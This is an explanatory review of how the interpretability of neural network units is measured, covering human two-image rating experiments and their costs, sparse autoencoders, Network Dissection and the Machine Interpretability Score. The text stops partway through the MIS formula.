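# Automated metrics for neural network interpretability: building them, checking them, and the experiments they make possible

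## What interpretability scores measure

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically until the program does well on example data. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, so its developers can grade its answers without knowing how it produces them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how networks produce their answers, usually by splitting a network into small parts and working out what each part does. An interpretability score is a number that expresses how well a person could understand one of those parts.

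Researchers first got interpretability scores by asking people questions. People are slow and expensive, and a network can have millions of parts, so other neural networks now do much of the rating. Researchers need to define the rating task before they can judge how well a machine does it.

### Units, activations and explanations

A unit is the part of a network that researchers are examining. The simplest choice is a neuron, one of the basic computing elements that make up a layer. In convolutional image networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture, researchers usually choose a channel, which is the full map of one filter's responses. A unit can also be a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. For each input, a unit outputs a number called its activation, and a high activation means the unit responds strongly.

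One unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from the 2010s, responds to dogs' heads at any angle. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) identified it in *Zoom In* using two kinds of picture. They collected the photographs that activate the unit most, and they generated a synthetic image by adjusting pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation, a technique called feature visualisation. The synthetic image has impossible geometry but shows clearly enough what the unit responds to. Either kind of picture can serve as an explanation, the general term for whatever a rater is given to help them understand a unit.

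For language models, the explanation is often a sentence. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit has an activation at every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) show a unit that activates on passages containing phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and on the word "regression". They gave such passages, with the activating tokens emphasised, to a second language model, which described the pattern as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. They then tested the description by having a language model use it to sort other passages into activating and non-activating ones.

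### Polysemanticity and sparse autoencoders

Unlike the dog detector, many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Another InceptionV1 neuron, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues applied feature visualisation to it, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things, which is evidence against the neuron detecting some subtle visual property that cats and cars share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Polysemantic units are hard to explain, and the connections between them are harder. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a researcher has 25 possible connections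 to disentangle.

The standard account of polysemanticity is superposition. Most concepts are absent from most inputs, so a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, with some interference between them. Bricken and colleagues also described a case where training favours polysemanticity without any superposition. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next word in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

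Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came in as a way round this. An SAE is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active entries from a large dictionary. If **x** is the list of activations in the layer, the SAE approximates it as

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

where **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is a direction in the layer and fᵢ(**x**) is the strength with which entry *i* is active. An entry of the dictionary is a latent; many papers say "feature". Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimise the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength of the active latents, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. From a layer of 512 neurons they made dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. The hope is that each latent has one meaning where each neuron had several, and the "return or reversal" unit above is in fact a latent.

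That training objective doesn't measure whether people can understand the latents, so an SAE can reconstruct a layer well with latents that nobody can make sense of. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily computed measure of whether their SAE was working and wrote that they had found nothing satisfactory. This gap accounts for much of the demand for interpretability scores.

Researchers again disagree about whether SAEs are needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Cammarata, who helped discover the early polysemantic neurons, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread them. He estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in one open language model (positive and negative activations counted separately) have one main job. Shone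 and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, that number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, so there are many neurons to interpret even if each has one main job.

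Part of this disagreement is about how to count concepts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, point out that the label "polysemantic" can depend on what counts as a single concept, and Cammarata gives a similar caution about the 90% figure. A score that counted meanings would have the same problem.

### Interpretability as prediction

Under the working definition behind most scores, a unit is interpretable to the extent that someone given an explanation of it can predict when it activates. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, apply this definition to images by having participants study example images for a unit and then pick which of two new images activates it more. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, consider a latent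 interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating examples from non-activating ones. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), observers predict where in a new image a feature fires. They also describe what the feature represents, and the two tests rank models in much the same order.

Prediction is a useful test because it has right answers. A rater gets no credit for merely feeling that a unit makes sense, and random guessing has a known expected score, which is 50% when there are two images to choose from. But the definition leaves several choices open, and they affect the score.

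One choice is whether to predict how strongly a unit activates or only whether it activates. Paulo and colleagues argue for predicting only whether it activates when the units are SAE latents. A latent is at zero almost everywhere (they put activating passages at less than 0.01% of the relevant text), so most of the variation in its activation is between zero and nonzero.

Another choice is whether to use a written explanation. When a language model predicts a unit's activity badly from an explanation, the unit may be incoherent, or the explanation may describe a coherent unit poorly. Paulo and Belrose avoid this ambiguity by showing the rater other activating examples instead of an explanation. They also doubt that every interpretable unit can be described in a few words.

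The choice of test inputs probably matters most. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. A test might use the five passages that activate the neuron most and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, about 0.5%, so the faulty explanation will nearly always get a perfect score.

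Huang and colleagues found this effect in real data. OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to explain neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL, with a test of this five-and-five kind, and Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. On test sentences built to catch both kinds of error, the explanations had a precision of 0.64 (the neuron activated in 64% of the cases where the explanation implied it would) and a recall of 0.50 (the explanation covered half of the cases where the neuron did activate). More recently, Tigges and colleagues report that their neuron descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire in a passage. The same caution applies to this figure because the comparison is with random text, which is usually the easiest kind to rule out.

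### What prediction leaves out

These scores concern the inputs that activate a unit. Bricken and colleagues list the unit's effect on the network's output as a separate requirement for a good decomposition. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes a model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the token "John" both when the topic is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when that neuron activates does not mention John. Both units have a simple effect, but they would get low prediction scores because neither has a simple input pattern.

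The opposite failure occurs when a unit tracks a concept that the network never uses. Huang and colleagues tested for this by transplanting activations between runs of a model. For example, a model given the prompt "The year after 2023 is" should answer 2024. They ran the model on a prompt with a different year, recorded the activation of a neuron said to represent years, and inserted that value into the run on the original prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to the one that follows the different year. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested play the causal role their explanations suggest.

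Scores for single units are also of little use for understanding circuits, the networks of connections through which units work together. Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers, a finding about the weights between units. Good scores for individual units do not explain the whole network, either. Paulo and Belrose ran a language model with predicted activations in place of the true ones, which should work if the predictions capture what matters, but the results were mostly negative.

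Another question is whether understanding a unit is useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This could not have been worked out in advance from a prediction score. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its priority from the long-term aim of fully decomposing models to practical work that can help with safety now or within about 18 months.

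### Tests with people and tests without

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations of interpretability by who takes part and how realistic the task is. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the help of a system's explanations. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. In one of their examples, participants see an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output. The two-image task applies the same idea to a single unit. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a proxy metric, an automated score that stands in for human judgement.

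Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them. In 2017, the proxies were properties such as a model's sparsity, and it was hard to say what experiment would validate those. The newer automated scores are easier to check because a machine takes roughly the same test as the human raters, so researchers can compare the results unit by unit. Paulo and Belrose accept language models as raters only to the extent that the models' judgements correlate strongly with people's. Even perfect agreement would only validate the proxy against the simplified task, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list the link from simplified tasks to real ones as an open problem.

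### Correlation, AUROC and balanced accuracy

Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the true activations are 0, 2 and 4 and the predictions are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is exactly 1, even though two of the three predictions are wrong, because the prediction rises by 1 each time the true activation rises by 2.

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two activating passages get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-activating passages get 0.6 and 0.1. The activating passage scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

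Balanced accuracy is the average of a rater's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives. It matters when one group is much larger. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines stored tests from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents, where a typical test has twenty activating passages and five non-activating ones. A rater who answers "yes" every time is right on 80% of the passages but has a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

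### Validity and reliability

A score is valid if it measures what its makers intend it to measure, and reliable if it comes out the same when the measurement is repeated. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too heavy is reliable, but its reading is not a valid measure of weight. A scale whose readings scatter by 5 kg in both directions around the true weight is unreliable, but it measures the right thing in the sense that a month's readings will average close to the true weight.

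A single person's answer is a noisy measure of a unit's interpretability. If 80% of people can pick the right image for a unit, two randomly chosen people will disagree 32% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues had 30 people judge each unit, which reduces the standard error for a unit like this to about 7 percentage points.

Chen's study shows that a score can be reliable without being valid. In the tests on Neuronpedia, a language model receives an explanation and a set of passages with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The software that prepares the passages marks more tokens in the non-activating ones, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in the activating ones. Chen wrote a rule that only counts marks, and supplied it with the number that non-activating passages have. Over 500 latents of the language model GPT-2 small, the rule reached a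 balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had the explanations reached 0.838. The rule gives the same answer on every repeat, but its score does not depend on the quality of the explanations. Chen did not find that the language models used the count, and does not show that published rankings of latents are wrong, but a score of 0.838 on such a test is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

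Reliability is easier to test than validity because it doesn't require an agreed standard of what interpretability is. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) argue that a metric must be shown to be reliable before anyone can claim it is valid. They found that average scores for SAE latents can hold steady while the scores of individual latents change considerably from one random sample of text to the next. A metric may therefore describe a whole dictionary reasonably well but be of little use for choosing which latent to study.

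## Measuring interpretability with human raters, and what it costs

Much of the human evidence on image networks comes from one experimental design, the two-image task. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to test whether synthetic images help people predict what a unit responds to.

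### The two-image task

The task is a two-alternative forced choice, so participants must pick one of two options. Nine reference images that activate the unit strongly appear on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it as little as possible appear on the other. Two query images appear between them, both new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant picks the query that seems to activate the unit more, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns whether the answer was right. In the later online version, workers only had to say which query matched one set of references better, so they didn't need to know what a neural network is.

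Zimmermann and colleagues drew the images from ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs. To build 20 trials for a unit, they ranked the photographs by activation, kept the top 180 as references and used the next 20 as queries. They divided the 180 into nine bands of 20 and gave each trial one image from each band, so the references in every trial covered the same range of activations. They did the same with the lowest-ranked photographs. The strongly activating query is therefore always among the top 200 photographs, or about the top 0.02%.

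Borowski and colleagues ran their experiments on InceptionV1, with 10 participants in the first and 23 in the second. In the first, participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The photographs were meant to be a simple baseline, but participants were more accurate with them than with the synthetic images, including when they saw a single reference image (73% versus about 65%).

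People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, which made it reasonable to recruit raters online. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave online participants a related task, predicting how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with no explanation. Other kinds of explanation, including simple ones, worked about as well as the synthetic images.

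Borowski and colleagues designed the two-image task to maximize participants' performance, so the 92% is closer to an upper bound than to a typical level of understanding. They also reported that they were often surprised when participants picked the right image for a difficult unit, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

### Nine networks, 767 units

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the task to test whether larger networks and larger training sets make units easier to understand. The nine networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images from the web. One was trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network.

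For each network, the researchers picked 84 units at random, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it, because later layers usually have more units and would otherwise dominate the sample. They based the sample size on a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample must be to detect an effect of a given size. In a pilot with lab members, two networks differed by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The researchers judged a 10-point gap large enough to matter in practice, and the analysis gave 86 units. They also wanted 30 answers per unit and 40 trials per worker. With 86 units, that would have required 64.5 workers, so they settled on 84 units and 63 workers for each network and type of reference image.

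The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and needed at least 2,000 accepted tasks and a 99% approval rate. Each did at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five catch trials that had obvious answers. The researchers threw out the answers of any worker who missed more than one catch trial, finished in under 135 seconds, took more than 2,500 seconds, or chose the same screen position over 90% of the time.

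These checks rejected 57,310 of the 133,310 answers (43%), leaving 76,000, although 10,570 of the rejected answers failed only because the worker had already taken part. The researchers released all the data as the ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI) dataset. It covers 767 units and includes the images, each worker's choice, confidence and reaction time, and, in a separate portion, the rejected answers. A unit's score is the share of answers that were correct. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) later named it the Human Interpretability Score (HIS) in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, to distinguish it from the automated version they proposed.

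### No gain from scale

With photographs as references, all nine networks averaged about 80%. Most of the differences between them were not statistically significant, and no network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of the nine. The networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs ranged from about 60% to about 85%, but the more accurate ones did not score higher. Synthetic images did worse than photographs for every network tested with both. Units within a single network differed far more than the network averages did.

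This is good evidence against a large benefit from scale but weaker evidence against a small one, because the study's sample size was chosen to detect gaps of about 10 points. Two later experiments with people also suggest that the task can fail to reveal differences between networks.

One problem is that participants can get the right answer by elimination. If one query resembles the weakly activating references, the other must be correct, even if the participant doesn't know what the unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* includes a control that replaces the nine strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on units from the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% on units from ViT-B/32. In the 2023 study, participants had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and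 80% on ViT-B/32. ViT-B/32 ranks higher when those scores are measured from the new baselines, at about 26 points above compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

The choice of unit also affects the results. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with 481 participants on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants found it easier to recognise a common pattern in the images for dictionary entries (the kind that SAEs produce) than in those for neurons, especially in deeper layers. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16, but the difference appeared only when the researchers compared dictionary entries, so a study of neurons or channels alone could have missed it.

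*Capability ≠ Interpretability* avoids both problems and still finds that newer networks are not easier to understand. It uses SAE latents and asks participants to click where a latent is active in a new image, so they cannot succeed by eliminating a wrong option. On a scale where 50 is chance, latents from an ordinary supervised network scored 86, while latents from four newer general-purpose networks of similar size scored between 71 and 80.

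### Harder queries

The 80% average depends heavily on using extreme query images. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned web images, keeping the references the same but taking queries from less extreme parts of the activation range. In the variant closest to the original experiment, the strongly activating query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Among 1.28 million photographs, such a query ranks around 12,800th, while the original queries ranked between 181st and 200th.

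Performance fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. It fell further when the queries came from the 95th percentile. A unit's score on the easy task also poorly predicted how much its score would drop on the harder ones, so the HIS, which is based on the easy task, can't be read as a general ranking of units.

One objection is that the harder task may be unfair. If a unit responds to one thing at the very top of its range and to something else lower down, references from the top can't prepare anyone for queries from below. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single smooth distribution in each. This is some reassurance, but GoogLeNet was not one of the two networks in the harder experiment, and a smooth distribution doesn't guarantee that the images along it have the same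 content. Even if the objection is correct, it would mean that the nine most typical photographs do not explain most of what the unit does. (By mistake, the researchers kept only 63 of the 80 units the same across difficulty levels. The fall is just as clear in those 63.)

### What the ratings cost

Each worker received $2.79 for a task of 40 real trials, based on a target wage of $15 an hour. That is about 11 minutes a task and 7 cents an answer. The researchers also paid workers whose answers they rejected. At that rate, 133,310 answers come to about 3,330 tasks and $9,300 in wages. With the marketplace's fees, the total was about $12,000.

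Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that rating all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers, or about 30 per unit, and cost around $25,000, or about $3.60 per unit. In their own study they spent $12,000 on 767 units, about $16 each, mostly because they collected more answers per unit. They accepted an average of 99 answers per unit because they tested many units with both photographs and synthetic images, and some at several levels of difficulty. They spent about $4.70 for every 30 accepted answers.

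These prices matter for measuring whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later scored more than 70 million units automatically, and estimated that doing the same with people would cost more than $1 billion, which fits the price of $16 a unit. At $3.60 a unit it would cost about $250 million, which is probably the fairer comparison if 30 answers per unit are enough. Giving those 2.1 billion answers would still take one person nearly 5,000 years of full-time work.

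Thirty answers also give only a rough estimate of a unit's score. For a unit at 80%, the standard error is about 7 points (√(0.8 × 0.2/30) ≈ 0.07), so the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 94%, which includes both mediocre and excellent units. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. This noise also limits how closely any automated score can agree with the human scores, a limit called the noise ceiling.

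The average for a network is much more precise than the score for a single unit. With a standard deviation of 15 points between units, as in the pilot, the standard error of an average over 84 units is 15/√84, or about 1.6 points. So the IMI data are better suited to comparing networks than to picking out individual units.

Researchers who only want to compare networks can save money by rating more features fewer times each. In a pilot, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found that the number of features mattered more than the number of repeats for a stable average. The study covered about 6,000 features in six networks by paying roughly 440 people $2.95 each, or about 22 cents a feature before fees. But each feature got fewer than two clicks on average, so the data provide very little information about any single feature.

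More demanding tasks take raters longer. In a user study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people used five images to work out what an SAE latent responded to, then predicted its activation in each of 16 patches in ten further images. The study covered only two latents because those alone took participants 25 minutes on average.

Checking a written explanation against every image in a dataset costs even more. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that it costs about $600 to check one explanation of one neuron with three raters per image. They wanted to measure the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept that the explanation names, and a small random sample of images would often miss a rare concept.

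They first cut the number of answers needed by a factor of about 30 by changing how they sampled images. They used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to guess which images would affect the correlation most, and showed raters those images more often. They then weighted each answer to correct for the uneven sampling.

The other saving came from handling mistakes better. In a test with known answers, crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a worker who looks at a thousand images will report it falsely about 130 times and correctly about once. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the votes using Bayes' rule, which takes the concept's rarity into account. If a concept has a 1% chance of being in an image, two "yes" votes out of three raise that chance to only about 6%, although a majority vote would count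 the concept as present. Three "yes" votes raise it to about 75%. This method reduced the number of ratings by a further factor of five, and the two savings together brought the cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720. Part of the saving comes from relying on SigLIP's guesses, so the result is not purely a human measurement.

### Experiments that researchers rated by hand

Many research teams have rated units themselves instead of using crowd workers. This is quick to organise, and the raters know what they are looking for. But few researchers have time to rate more than a few hundred units, and two well-known experiments show which questions such small samples leave unanswered.

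In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) studied a network that learned by trial and error to play CoinRun, a platform game that generates its levels at random. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are diverse enough. To test it, they trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, two for each number of levels. Two researchers independently rated eight features from each network on whether the feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its influence on the network's estimate of success made sense. The table gives averages over the two networks and, for interpretability, also over the two raters.

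| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4%–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6%–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10%–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24%–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54%–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75%–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70%–96% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be explained by noise in the ratings, but the details are much less certain. One rater judged 53% of the features in a 100-level network interpretable, while the other judged 9% of them interpretable. With this much disagreement and only two networks per row, we can't tell whether interpretability stays flat up to 1,000 levels while performance on unseen levels is already improving. This matters because Hilton and colleagues suspect that diversity produces interpretable features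 by forcing the network to generalise.

The raters were not supposed to know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes infer it from the smoothness of the network's estimates of success. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which can exaggerate a trend. The experiment covered one game and one layer of one kind of network. The researchers called the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

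Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested a new activation function, the formula that computes a neuron's output, in language models. In a standard model, each neuron's output depends only on its own input. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) instead multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest. A neuron's output therefore shrinks when other neurons in its layer have larger inputs. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and four equal inputs of 1 become ¼ each. The researchers hoped this would discourage the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

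"Softmax Linear Units" compared SoLU models with standard ones at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64. Three of the paper's authors rated 60 neurons from each model in random order, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. Another 60 neurons from a control model brought the total to 660. At that pace, rating them all once takes between 11 and 22 hours.

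In the models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 240 neurons of each kind, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points. In the 64-layer model, which was the largest and the closest to models in real use at the time, the share rose from 33% to 42%. That comparison used only 60 neurons of each kind, so the standard error of the 9-point difference is about 9 points. The result is compatible with no benefit and, barely, with the full 25-point gain seen in the smaller models. Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, but the experiment couldn't test this.

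The raters also applied different standards. In the standard models, one rater found about 20% of neurons interpretable and the other two found about 40%, although all three found about 60% interpretable in the SoLU models. When they discussed the difference afterwards, the stricter rater seemed to have been less willing to overlook weak activations.

Weak activations were a problem for the whole experiment. SoLU on its own made the models perform like standard models 30–50% smaller, so the researchers added a normalisation step that rescales a layer's outputs. This restored performance, but it also lets the model amplify small activations that SoLU had suppressed, and concepts spread over many neurons can survive in those small activations. Raters who see only the strongest activations would miss them. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had become more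 pessimistic about their measure and that it was probably not a good guide for experiments on model design. Rating more neurons in the same way would have reduced the uncertainty about the 64-layer model, but would not have shown what the neurons were doing at lower activations.

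## Building an automated score for image-network units

To replace human raters, researchers need another way to recognise what a unit's images have in common. One option is a dataset in which people have already labelled the concepts, because the same labels work for every network. Another is a model that measures how similar two images look, which can do the two-image task instead of a person.

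### Matching units to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored units against Broden, a dataset they built from several collections of labelled images. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. Software gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

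For each channel, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the labels and marked the pixels that reached the threshold. If Mₖ(x) is the area marked for unit *k* in image *x*, and L꜀(x) is the area labelled with concept *c*, the unit's score for that concept is the intersection over union (IoU):

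IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

The numerator counts the pixels in both areas, and the denominator counts the pixels in either. The sums run over all images with labels of the same category as *c*. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, it counts only for the one with the highest IoU. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect, so ten dog detectors add only one to the score.

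Suppose the dataset has 10 million pixels and lamps cover 30,000 of them. The area marked for a unit is 0.5% of the total, or 50,000 pixels. If 12,000 of those pixels are on lamps, the two areas together cover 68,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.18. The unit would still pass with an overlap of only 3,100 pixels, although 94% of its marked area would be on something else.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best examples in *Network Dissection* reach an IoU of only about 0.3. But 0.04 is well above chance for any one concept. In the lamp example, 50,000 pixels marked at random would overlap with lamps by about 150 pixels, a twentieth of the overlap required to reach the cut-off. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters the number of detectors counted in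 each network but not how the networks rank. The counts are therefore better suited to comparing networks than to estimating what share of a network's units people could understand.

The fixed 0.5% threshold also limits the maximum score. Every pixel is assigned one of eleven colours, so the average colour covers about 9% of pixels. A unit that marks only pixels of that colour would have an IoU of about 0.5/9, or 0.055, just above the pass mark of 0.04. No unit could pass for a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels.

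A bigger problem is that the list of concepts is fixed. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit gets a low score if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. Broden does not distinguish positions such as "left" and "top", and none of its categories covers simple shapes such as the curves that some InceptionV1 units detect.

The gaps showed when human raters judged labels for the interpretable units of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. In the fifth convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to Broden's small choice of colours and textures. A short list can also produce labels that are close but wrong. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network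 Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit that people described as a window detector and the method labelled "chequered". A longer list would help, but people would have to label each new concept across the dataset.

### Comparing images directly

Zimmermann and colleagues released their human ratings in 2023 partly so that others could use them to build an automated score. They had tried two simple predictors, the sparsity of a unit's activations and the local contrast in its activation maps, but neither had a meaningful relationship with how well people understood the unit. This suggested that an automated score would have to take into account what is in the images.

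Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, did this by measuring how similar a unit's top images are to each other. If x₁ to x₅ are the five images that activate the unit most, its interpretability index is

II = (1/5) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(xⱼ, xₖ)

where sim is a measure of image similarity. (A true average would divide by 25, but this only changes the scale, which is arbitrary.) Klindt and colleagues compared three measures of similarity. One uses the average colour of each image, and another checks whether two images belong to the same class. The third, LPIPS, runs both images through an image classifier and adds up the weighted differences between their activations at several layers.

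To check the index, Klindt and colleagues also automated the two-image task, which they called in-silico psychophysics. Their program compares each query with the nine strongly activating references, keeps the similarity to the closest one, and picks the query with the higher value. With LPIPS as the similarity measure, its choices matched human choices fairly well for early layers of a ResNet-50, with an AUROC of up to 0.71. It did worse on later layers, so they concentrated on an early one.

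The index takes little compute, but it leaves out the images that don't activate the unit. In a dataset of only birds on branches, every unit's top images would look alike and every unit would score well. The two-image task avoids this because the program has to tell two images apart. But Klindt and colleagues found that the program's accuracy was often at its maximum, so accuracy could not separate good units from very good ones. A correct answer counts the same whether the chosen query matched much better than the other or only slightly better.

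### The Machine Interpretability Score

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and colleagues proposed the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), which also depends on how clear-cut each answer is. It uses the same task as the human experiments. In the formulas below, E⁺ and E⁻ are the sets of strongly and weakly activating references, and q⁺ and q⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating queries.

The similarity scores come from DreamSim, a model that turns each image into a list of numbers using several pre-trained vision networks. Its developers trained it further to match people's judgements of which images look alike. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

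The calculation starts with the average similarity between a query *q* and the nine references in a set E, written s(q, E). Each query then gets a number for how much closer it is to the strongly activating references than to the weakly activating ones:

Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

The task is easy if Δ⁺ is much larger than Δ⁻. Taking differences removes irrelevant effects. If q⁺ resembles almost every image, both terms in Δ⁺ rise equally and Δ⁺ stays the same. If almost every image resembles the references in E⁺, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ rise together and the gap between them stays the same.

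A sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), turns the result into a probability of answering correctly:

p = σ(α · (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

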